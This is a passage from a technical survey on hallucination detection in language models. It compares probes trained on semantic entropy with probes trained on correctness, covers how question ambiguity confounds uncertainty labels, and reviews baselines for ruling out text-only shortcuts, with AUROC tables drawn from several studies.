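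Token probabilities were no more reliable. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on.

A model can therefore become more accurate while its errors become harder to detect from consistency. Suppose that reasoning cuts the 40 errors in the opening table to 20, and that 5 of those errors and 10 of the 80 right answers are inconsistent. The detector that finds every inconsistency would flag these 15 answers, and its AUROC on errors would fall from 0.73 to 0.56.

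## Training on semantic entropy or on correctness

Correctness is the natural criterion for catching wrong answers, but it may not be the best training target. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues reported that probes trained on semantic entropy catch wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness when tested on questions from an unfamiliar dataset. Two years later, *The Confidence Manifold* reported that entropy-trained probes fail where correctness-trained probes succeed, but the two experiments differed in much more than their training labels.

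### The original comparison

Kossen and colleagues trained two logistic regressions for each model, one to predict whether semantic entropy was high and one to predict whether the model's answer was right. Both had the same number of training examples, 2,000 for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences. The entropy labels came from ten sampled answers per question. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, BioASQ and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages they left out. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers, Llama-3-70B gave full sentences, and Llama-2-70B did both.

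On new questions from the training dataset, the two kinds of probe were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. The entropy probe's average AUROC was between 2.0 points lower and 2.8 points higher, where a point is 0.01. On the other datasets, it was ahead for every model:

| Model | Entropy probe's lead (AUROC points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 9.9 | 2.9 |
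| Llama-2-7B | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, two answer lengths | 7.9 and 2.2 | 3.0 and 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.2 | 1.9 |

The tie on familiar data is a good result for the entropy probes, because they were trained without reference answers. On unfamiliar data, neither probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples. That method uses no training data, so a change of dataset can't hurt it in the same way.

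The paper describes the split between training and test data in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three. But according to the captions of two layer-by-layer charts, each probe was trained on every dataset except the one it was tested on. An appendix confirms that the tables and bar charts, and so the leads above, come from probes trained on a single dataset. The layer-by-layer charts may have used the other split, or their captions may be wrong. If the captions are right, the entropy probes for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B kept their lead even after training on three datasets, which would be stronger evidence for the entropy label than the tables provide.

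The probes compared in the tables also read different layers. Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five adjacent layers, chosen separately for each label by performance on familiar data. In Mistral-7B, the entropy probe read layers 28 to 32 and the accuracy probe read layers 12 to 16. The choice of layers could therefore explain some of the 10.5-point lead, but probably not all of it, because the layer charts also show entropy probes ahead on unfamiliar data at a range of depths.

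### Why entropy might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first, described earlier, is that semantic entropy is internal to the model and so easier to read from hidden states than correctness, whose labels are external and sometimes noisy. The second is that accuracy probes learn cues specific to the training dataset. If a model does well on that dataset's sports questions and badly on its chemistry questions, a probe can score well by recognizing the topic, but recognizing those topics will not help on a dataset about medicine.

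On familiar data, probes trained on semantic entropy and probes trained on correctness performed about equally well. This counts against the idea that entropy probes do better because entropy is internal to the model. If correctness were simply harder to read from hidden states, the entropy probes should have done better on familiar data too. How easily a probe can predict a target is also a poor guide to how useful the probe is, as the probes for stated confidence showed.

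Dataset-specific cues fit the pattern better, because they would help a probe on the dataset it was trained on and fail on others. But this explanation is incomplete, since entropy probes can learn such cues too. A model may answer more consistently on some topics than on others, and Kossen and colleagues suspected that a probe on BioASQ was detecting yes-or-no questions.

Training both probes on several datasets at once would help to separate the explanations. Cues that work in only one dataset would then be less useful, so if the accuracy probe does worse because it relies on such cues, the gap between the probes should close. If the entropy probe does better because entropy is internal to the model, the gap should remain.

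Training accuracy probes on better correctness labels would test whether noise is to blame. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by word overlap and full sentences with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Srey and colleagues trained accuracy probes on labels from ROUGE, AlignScore and a Gemini judge, and the judge's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC. On SciQ, a set of science questions, ROUGE-L agreed with a human grader on 55% of answers, while the judge agreed with the human on 94%. Training on word-overlap labels may therefore have weakened the accuracy probes in Kossen and colleagues' short-answer comparison. But they also graded the test answers by word overlap, so an accuracy probe would have scored higher if it had learned that method's biases.

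### Entropy labels for supplied answers

*The Confidence Manifold* used TruthfulQA, which lists right and wrong answers to each of its 817 questions. The researchers gave eleven models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, a question with one of its listed answers and trained probes on the hidden state of the last token. Probes trained on correctness reached an AUROC of 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 and up to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper reports that probes trained on semantic entropy "failed to separate" wrong answers from right ones, but it gives no score for them.

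How much this failure means depends on how each supplied answer got its entropy label. Semantic entropy is a property of a question, so the obvious method gives both answers to a question the same value. If the entropy for Australia's capital is 0.50 nats, "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both labeled 0.50, and a probe that predicts this label perfectly must give them the same score.

Across the whole dataset, the right and wrong answers would have identical sets of scores, so the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. For example, if two questions have entropies of 0.50 and 0, and each has one right and one wrong answer, the probe orders one of the four wrong-right pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the other two. The AUROC would still be 0.5 for any number of questions, however much the probe had learned about the model's uncertainty.

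The researchers may have used a different method, because the average entropies mentioned earlier, 0.060 nats for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, would be equal if the two answers to each question shared a value. The paper says only that they sampled five completions per prompt. If the prompt contained the supplied answer, the label measures how varied the model's text is when that answer is in the prompt, not how uncertain the model is about the question. If "right" and "wrong" instead refer to answers the model generated, the entropy figures and the accuracy probes' scores come from different sets of answers. Either way, the comparison is not a fair test of the two training targets.

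The entropy labels would also have contained very little information. With five samples, the smallest nonzero entropy is 0.50 nats, from a four-to-one split. If the researchers estimated entropy by counting samples, an average of 0.060 nats for right answers means that at most 12% of those sets contained any disagreement. For wrong answers, the limit is 23%. A probe would have few high-entropy cases to learn from. In Kossen and colleagues' data, by contrast, Llama-2-7B averaged 1.84 nats on TriviaQA.

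The label does cause this part of the failure, since entropy can't identify misconceptions that a model repeats consistently. But that conclusion applies to only one kind of error, and Kossen and colleagues tested mostly ordinary trivia and search questions.

### Standard questions and the model's own answers

*The Confidence Manifold* itself limits its claim for hidden states. It reports that their advantage over measures based on the model's output disappears on standard questions. The experiment behind this compared P(True) with a simple detector that checks whether a hidden state is closer to the average state for right answers or for wrong ones. On 500 cases per dataset, the AUROCs for Qwen2-7B were:

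| Dataset | P(True) | Hidden-state detector |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The gap is large only for misconceptions. This test did not include semantic entropy, so the near-tie on the other three datasets applies only to P(True) and does not show how entropy would have done there.

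All these scores are for supplied answers, and detectors score much lower when a model writes its own. On CommonsenseQA, where software can grade the chosen letter exactly, the hidden-state detector for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. One likely reason is that a supplied wrong answer can be one the model would never give, while its own errors are the answers it assigned the highest probability. The researchers also had the model write free answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but they reported no AUROC because their two automatic graders agreed too little.

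Kossen and colleagues scored their probes on answers the model had written itself, whether a probe read the end of the question or the end of the answer. Their scores therefore can't be compared with the 0.80 to 0.97 from TruthfulQA. A drop of 27 points from this one change is larger than any difference they found between labels.

### One training dataset or several

An accuracy probe trained only on TruthfulQA transferred badly. Across eight models, its average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER was between 0.39 and 0.66. The researchers then trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth:

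| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Joint training raised the scores of the five instruction-tuned models to between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

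The label was correctness in both cases, so these gains support the idea that accuracy probes trained on one dataset learn its peculiarities. They don't prove that variety helped. TruthfulQA is an unusual dataset to train on, and three datasets may do better because one of them resembles the test set. Training on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA separately would show how much of the improvement comes from combining them.

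Some transfers were worse than guessing. On HaluEval, a benchmark of true and invented answers, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98. The hidden states clearly contained enough information to separate HaluEval's true and invented answers, but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction. The transfer averages of 0.39 to 0.66 exclude HaluEval because its format is so different, which makes them look better than they would otherwise.

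The number of inputs to a probe also affects its scores. For Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA with all 3,584 numbers in the hidden state scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. Compressing each hidden state to the five combinations of numbers that varied most closely with correctness in the training data raised the scores to 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79, with no change to the label.

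The probes in Kossen and colleagues' tables had many more inputs. Five layers of Llama-2-7B give 20,480 inputs, and the training set had 2,000 questions, so a probe could easily fit patterns peculiar to one dataset. The entropy probe had the same number of inputs, but accuracy labels may be correlated with more of these patterns. Repeating the comparison with compressed hidden states would show whether the entropy probe still does better.

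### Accuracy probes with different inputs

Srey and colleagues varied the inputs while keeping correctness as the label. They did not train any probes on semantic entropy, so their study doesn't show which target is better, but it shows how well accuracy probes can transfer. They used seven datasets in three formats (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice) and trained each probe on a single dataset.

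| Input to the probe | Same dataset (average of five models) | New dataset, same format (Qwen-3-8B) | New format (Qwen-3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's final hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the question relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. A linear probe on three numbers can't learn to recognize topics in any detail. Such a probe does worse on familiar data but loses almost nothing when the format changes. With Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage, but the individual inputs ranked quite differently, so internal variance is not a safe choice for every model.

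Training a probe on correctness therefore does not necessarily prevent it from transferring. Given the third number, the two camps could also compromise by using a measure of uncertainty as an input and keeping correctness as the label.

In the table, hidden-state probes lost little performance on a new dataset in the same format but a great deal on one in a new format. This may also help explain why Kossen and colleagues found an especially large lead for entropy probes over accuracy probes on BioASQ, which has many yes-or-no questions. If the accuracy probes did worse because of the format, BioASQ could account for much of the average lead. Recomputing the average lead without BioASQ would test this.

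Srey and colleagues also applied accuracy probes trained on short benchmark answers to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. They compared the probes with semantic entropy from five samples. The average AUROCs over eight kinds of text were:

| Model | Sampled semantic entropy | Probe on the last hidden state | Probe on internal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
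| Qwen-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The last-hidden-state probe, which is closest in design to the accuracy probes of Kossen and colleagues, did worse than sampled entropy on all three models, while the internal-variance probe did better than entropy on two of them. This comparison uses sampled entropy itself, not a probe trained to predict it, but it shows again that an accuracy probe's relative performance under transfer depends heavily on its inputs.

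### A third training target

In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added another label that needs no answer key. They sample several answers from a model, group those that are compatible in meaning, and give the same model a multiple-choice question with one answer from each group and "None of the above" as the last option. The label is the probability the model gives to its original answer. In the Australia example, the options would be "Sydney", "Canberra" and "None of the above". If the original answer was "Sydney" and the model gives it 70%, the label is 0.70.

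Unlike semantic entropy, this score applies to a particular answer, so it could separate "Sydney" from "Canberra" even when both are supplied. With 16 extra samples per question and GPT-4.1 as the grader, it also detected wrong answers better than entropy for all seven models tested. For Qwen2.5-32B, its AUROC was 0.941 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.871 for entropy, and 0.851 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.812.

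These figures describe the labels, but they matter for probes too, because a probe that reproduced its label exactly would get the same score. A probe can do somewhat better than a noisy label by averaging out sampling errors, but nothing in its training teaches it to detect wrong answers that the label consistently marks as safe. Correctness labels don't have this limit because they mark those answers as wrong.

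Cao and colleagues then trained probes for Qwen2.5-32B on 70% of their TriviaQA questions and tested them on the rest and on Natural Questions. They compared four training targets: semantic entropy split into high and low, correctness, their own score split at 0.5, and their own score as a number between 0 and 1. By Brier score, the probe trained on the unsplit score did about as well as the correctness probe on TriviaQA, and substantially better than both the correctness and entropy probes on Natural Questions.

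Semantic entropy and the new score both come from the model alone, but they did not produce equally good probes. This suggests that being internal is not enough to make a label transfer. The new score may produce better probes because it follows correctness more closely, or because it keeps degrees of confidence that a yes-or-no label discards. The second explanation looks weaker for entropy, since Kossen and colleagues saw no improvement in early tests of graded entropy labels.

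The Brier score can also penalize an entropy probe that ranks answers well, because the probe outputs the probability of high entropy, which need not equal the probability of a wrong answer. Accuracy probes have a related problem on a new dataset. Suppose a model gets 80% of the training questions right and 50% of the new ones. If a probe's predictions still average 80%, that adds at least 0.3², or 0.09, to its Brier score, even if it ranks the answers as well as before. A comparison of training targets should therefore report AUROC as well, and use a few labeled examples to rescale each probe's output before computing a Brier score.

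### How much the label explains

The four studies allow a rough comparison of how much each choice changes a detector's AUROC when correctness is the criterion. The rows come from different models and datasets, so only large differences between them mean much.

| What changed | Difference in AUROC points |
|---|---|
| Entropy label instead of correctness, familiar dataset | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| Entropy label instead of correctness, new dataset | +2.2 to +10.5 |
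| Three training datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone, instruction-tuned models | +11 to +41 |
| Supplied answers instead of the model's own, CommonsenseQA | +27 |
| Internal variance instead of the last hidden state, new format | +14 |

The differences due to the label alone are the smallest. For ordinary questions from a familiar dataset, the choice of label hardly affects performance, and entropy is more practical because it needs no answer key. Correctness is the better target for misconceptions that a model repeats consistently.

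The cause of the entropy probe's lead on new datasets is less clear. The lead appeared for every model, so it is probably real for probes trained on one dataset with thousands of inputs. But more varied training data and simpler inputs each improved accuracy probes by more than most of the leads Kossen and colleagues measured. Their comparison therefore gives a developer who has correctness labels from several datasets little reason to replace them with entropy labels.

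A decisive experiment would use only answers the model wrote itself, have people check a sample of them, and train both probes on the same layers. It would compare training on one dataset with training on three together, and full hidden states with compressed ones. If the entropy probe still did better after joint training on compressed states, its advantage would come from the label rather than from how the accuracy probes were trained, and if the advantage disappeared, the reverse would be true.

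## Questions with more than one right answer

A model that alternates between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia is missing a fact, but a model may also vary its answers because a question has several right ones. Labels that ignore this difference can mark a well-informed model as uncertain, and a probe trained on them will learn to do the same.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from the question itself *aleatoric*. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. Only insulin is right, so a model that sometimes answers cortisol doesn't know the answer. But heat, fuel and oxygen are all right answers when someone asks for one part of the fire triangle, and a model that knows all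 three may name a different one each time.

A question can also have more than one right answer because it is unclear. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking what it is called when you mix up a word's letters. The answer is "anagram" if the question is about wordplay and "dyslexia" if it is about a learning disability. The person asking can settle this by saying which they meant, whereas a question asking for one part of the fire triangle has several right answers even when its meaning is clear.

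Questions with more than one right answer are common in benchmarks. AmbigQA found ambiguity in more than half of the real search queries in its dataset. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the ambiguous share of TriviaQA at about 16%, but they also report that Llama-3.1-8B got 85.7% of the clear questions right, 79.9% of the ambiguous ones and 82.9% overall. Those accuracies imply that a language model had labeled about 48% of the test questions ambiguous.

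### One unclear question under each label

Suppose a model answers the question about mixed-up letters ten times, giving "anagram" six times and "dyslexia" four times. It states 95% confidence in "anagram", and the answer key lists only "dyslexia".

| Label | Value | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of "anagram" | Wrong | The answer is valid |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.4 | It would be 1.0 if the key had both answers |
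| Sampling agreement | 0.6 | The model looks unsure but may know both answers |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 nats | Close to the maximum for two meanings, 0.69 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.95 | Reasonable for wordplay, but overconfident by this key |

Adding "anagram" to the key would correct the first two values, but agreement and entropy would stay the same. A longer key can also make correctness uninformative. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested five models on 100 yes-or-no questions. For most of them, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, the evidence conflicted and both "yes" and "no" counted as right. All five models scored 100% on those questions, as would random guessing between "yes" and "no".

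Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions with one clear answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) does this and counts a question as within a model's knowledge if the model's greedy answer is right. But one of its three datasets is TriviaQA, so some unclear questions probably remain.

### Reference distributions

Tomov and colleagues replaced the single right answer with a probability for each valid one. If $p^*$ is this reference distribution over meanings and $p$ is the model's own distribution, total uncertainty splits into two parts:

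$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p^*(y)}_{\text{from the question}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{from missing knowledge}}.$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives each answer as often as the reference does. If only one answer is right, the first term is zero and the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that answer. In the Australia question, the model says Canberra 20% of the time, so the KL divergence is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

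The researchers built the reference by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with keywords from the question. They had a model check that the passages stated the fact. For the name of one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several valid answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

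A model that answers in the same proportions as Wikipedia has a KL divergence of zero and a semantic entropy of 0.63 nats. A model that always outputs "Elsa" has a semantic entropy of zero but a KL divergence of about 0.9, because Tomov and colleagues give a missing answer a probability of 0.01. Semantic entropy therefore ranks the two models in the opposite order from KL divergence, the reference measure.

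The researchers tested detectors on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They also trained linear probes to predict the KL divergence from the last token of the question. The scores below work like AUROC, and measure how often a detector puts two questions in the same order as the KL divergence:

| Detector | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
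| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues describe performance on the two ambiguous datasets as close to random, a description that fits MAQA better than AmbigQA. When they turned the KL divergence into a yes-or-no label, semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B scored 0.93 on TriviaQA, 0.75 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on MAQA.

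They also conclude that hidden states contain no information about missing knowledge beyond what the distribution of answers shows. That is doubtful, because the linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.04 to 0.07 on MAQA for all six models. Training on the label gave the probe an advantage, but it had few training examples.

Semantic entropy did worse on MAQA as models grew. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the method's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often have not learned any valid answer and respond arbitrarily, so variation in their answers still indicates missing knowledge. Larger models are more likely to give different answers that are all valid.

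The label rests on the strong assumption that a well-informed model would give each valid answer about as often as Wikipedia mentions it. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but under this label it counts as lacking knowledge. Instruction-tuned models often give the same answer every time, and Tomov and colleagues found that these models' answers had zero entropy on most questions. For a user who needs only one valid answer, an answer key that accepts any valid answer is a better criterion.

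### A larger model as the reference

An earlier paper, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024), used a larger model's certainty, rather than an answer key, to label a smaller model's uncertainty about the next token. A small model may be unsure what comes after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but a well-informed one would not be. Even a perfect model would be unsure what comes after "Vänern is", because many continuations are natural.

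One study used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, and kept tokens for which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. It treated the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge if a larger LLaMA had an entropy near zero at the same point, and as inherent in the text if the larger model's entropy was also 2 to 3 bits.

Linear probes on the small model separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. The small model's own entropy scored 0.54. Without further training, the probes scored 0.79 to 0.88 on code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums. The probes scored lower with a pair of smaller Pythia models, at 0.86 on Wikipedia and 0.68 to 0.80 elsewhere.

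These scores are higher because the researchers left out the cases in between. When they included those cases and split the larger model's entropy at 1 bit, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter reference fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

The label is reliable only if the larger model has learned everything that can be known. If neither model has learned a fact, the label wrongly attributes their uncertainty to the text. The label also counts the larger model's error as knowledge when that model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Ahdritz and colleagues accept such cases as label noise. The method can't help a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

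In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoid the second model by using the same model, given the best possible prompt, as the reference. Nobody can find that prompt, so they estimate how far the model is from the reference using three features of its hidden states: reliance on a supplied passage, comprehension of it, and honesty. They test this on questions that come with a passage. The best-prompted model is a plausible reference there because the passage contains the needed information, but it is much less plausible for facts the model never learned.

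### Labels for ambiguity

Other researchers label the question itself as ambiguous or clear. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, where the answer can depend on an unstated time or place. They averaged the hidden states over the question's tokens and trained linear probes on 400 questions of each kind. In three models, the probes classified 90.7% to 97.1% of new questions correctly. Probes that used only a few of the hidden state's numbers, sometimes just one, were nearly as accurate.

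Staliūnaitė and colleagues got a much lower result on AmbigQA, where the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B predicted ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. They warn that if the clear questions are ambiguous ones with the missing detail added, a probe can succeed by detecting the extra wording. For example, "When did the US version of The Office end?" is longer and more specific than "When did The Office end?" The extra wording may explain the higher scores of Zhang and colleagues, whose signal appeared in early layers. A classifier trained on question length alone would be a useful check.

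In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn clear medical questions into vague ones by removing details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. Their probes detected the vague versions with an AUROC of 0.89 to nearly 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. People who checked the rewritten questions approved more than 95% of them. However, the model wrote only the vague questions, so a probe could also score well by detecting that model's style.

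The researchers then replaced each vague question the probe flagged with its clear original, as if the user had clarified it. Accuracy rose by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points. But every question in this test was vague, so a detector that flagged everything would probably have done at least as well. Including clear questions would show how often the system asks for clarification unnecessarily.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity from a question's possible readings. A model lists clarifications of the question and groups those that mean the same thing, and the measure of ambiguity is the entropy of the groups. If three clarifications of "When did The Office end?" refer to the US series and two to the UK one, the entropy is 0.67 nats.

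This avoids two errors that answers can introduce. A model that has learned only the US date may give it for both series, which hides the ambiguity. A model that has learned neither date may give different dates for two wordings of the same reading, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

A version that also weighted readings by their likelihood detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633 across three datasets. The best answer-based method reached 0.609 and produced several times as much text. On AmbigQA, the two approaches were nearly tied. These scores are modest, so a probe trained on the resulting labels would learn from many errors. The method also assumes that the model can list the plausible readings, and it excludes clear questions with several valid answers.

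Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether ambiguity labels help predict wrong answers. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then weighted the two by the estimated probability that a question was ambiguous. Their metric is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting all the wrong ones first. With semantic entropy as the input, the score for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA rose from 0.641 to 0.759.

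Using the dataset's own ambiguity labels instead of estimates raised the score only to 0.673. The researchers attribute the larger gain from the estimates to the finer scale of the estimated probabilities. But the estimates probably also drew on other uncertainty metrics, which contain information about errors. When the error predictor already had all six metrics, the improvement shrank from 0.118 to 0.008.

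### Can the two sources be separated?

Tomov and colleagues prove that missing knowledge can't be distinguished from ambiguity using a model's answers alone. In the example of the mixed-up letters, the model outputs "anagram" 60% of the time and "dyslexia" 40%. If the reference has the same proportions, no knowledge is missing. If only "dyslexia" is right, the KL divergence is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. The model's answers are identical in both cases, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the two. The proof does not cover hidden states.

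Researchers also classify these questions differently. Tomov and colleagues focus on variation that no clarification could remove, whereas Nahum and colleagues study only unclear questions. Yet one of Tomov and colleagues' examples is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and a doctor could narrow the list by asking about the patient. Liu and colleagues treat such details, when missing, as ambiguity that the user can resolve.

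Whether a question seems ambiguous can also depend on the model's knowledge. A model that has no information about the UK version of *The Office* can't list it as a possible reading of a question about the show, so the question seems clear.

Nahum and colleagues argue that a full separation is often unnecessary, because a system deciding whether to ask for clarification only needs to detect whether the question is unclear. On AmbigQA, one version of their measure gave the highest final accuracy of the uncertainty-based rules they tested for this decision, though by small margins. The argument is reasonable here because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary question, and the system can still look up the answer after the user replies.

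It is weaker for a system that decides whether to search for a missing fact. If varied answers are wrongly labeled as a result of the question's wording, the system may skip a search it needs. Removing knowledge from a model gives cleaner training examples for this use. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* made models unlearn easy science questions, then trained probes on the altered models to predict correctness. On difficult questions put to the original models, these probes were better calibrated than probes trained without unlearning. The questions did not change, so ambiguity can't explain the added errors. However, a model that has unlearned a fact may differ internally from one that never learned it.

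## Tests that do not rely on any one label

A probe learns whatever predicts its training label, and that may have nothing to do with uncertainty. Suppose a dataset has 40 yes-or-no questions and 60 open questions. The model's answers have low entropy on 36 of the yes-or-no questions and high entropy on 48 of the open ones. A detector that flags every open question as uncertain has an AUROC of 0.84 against the entropy label, although it uses no information about the model. Kossen and colleagues suspected that this shortcut explained their very high scores on BioASQ, which has many yes-or-no questions.

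Single words can also be cues. Ghosh and colleagues' word-frequency classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe's signal appeared in 9 of the 11 factual-recall cases. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the least popular PopQA questions, the classifier scored 0.79 and the probe scored 0.70.

Deeper in the network, the probe outperforms the word classifier. At its best layer, it led in all 11 cases, by 0.04 to 0.13. That lead is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only cases where the probe won at some depth, and the best result from 21 depths will be partly due to luck. Even so, word counts probably can't explain all of the later signal, though they could explain all of the early signal in most cases.

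Four kinds of test can help to separate uncertainty from such cues:

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with text-only classifiers and shuffled labels | Simple text cues and chance | Subtler cues in the question |
| Change what the model knows | Cues that stay the same when knowledge changes | Reactions to other effects of the change |
| Push the hidden state along the probe's direction | A signal with no influence on the output | Directions that control wording or refusal |
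| Compare with other labels | Quirks of a single label | Cues that all the labels share |

### Text-only baselines and shuffled labels

A word classifier misses cues that depend on meaning. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used a stronger baseline, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. The encoder is good at recognizing topics but too small to store many facts. A classifier using only the encoder's vectors predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

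They name three shortcuts behind these scores. Llama may do better in some subjects than others, yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, and some answer keys are incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong. A classifier can learn which topics have such gaps.

To weaken the subject shortcut, Seo and colleagues split two datasets so that the training and test questions came from different subjects. The probe was a small neural network on Llama's hidden states:

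| Dataset | Subjects in training and test | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short answers) | Shared | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel (short answers) | Different | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain (long answers) | Shared | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain (long answers) | Different | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, the probe's score fell after the split, but its lead over the text classifier roughly doubled, from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that probes draw more on the model's own state once shortcuts are gone. The larger lead doesn't show this, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and the text classifier's score of 0.83 before the split left the probe only 0.17 to gain. The probe gained 35% of the available room before the split and 30% after it. On Explain, the share it gained fell from 50% to 17%, so much of what looked like self-knowledge there must have been specific to the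 subjects.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's result could be due to chance, including the luck of picking the best of many layers. A researcher reassigns the labels at random, trains new probes and checks that the real probe beats them. In Kazei's experiments, shuffling showed that a margin of about one percentage point over the text baselines is no evidence of a signal. But shuffling can't replace a text baseline, because it breaks the link between the label and every cue at once. A probe that only recognizes yes-or-no questions would therefore pass easily.

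Comparing a probe with a text baseline can also show for which labels the hidden states add information beyond the text. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's correctness probe barely beat a baseline that used the question's features. With the same questions and method, a probe that separated refusals from wrong answers beat the best text baseline by 7.4 percentage points. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and on those questions the lead was 9.6 points. Over all questions, the lead was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

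A probe that fails to beat a text baseline may still be reading more than the text. Models are often unsure about obscure people, whose names appear in the questions, so the words and the uncertainty predict each other. A probe could therefore tie with the baseline by reading either one, and the score would not show which.

How good a probe looks also depends on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.76 and beat a word classifier by 0.11. It beat a predictor fitted to the model's output entropy by only 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.14. Because that interval includes zero, a developer has reason to use entropy instead, which is easy to compute. The small lead matters less to a scientist asking whether the probe reads uncertainty, because output entropy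 is itself a measure of uncertainty and the two should give similar results.

### Changing what the model knows

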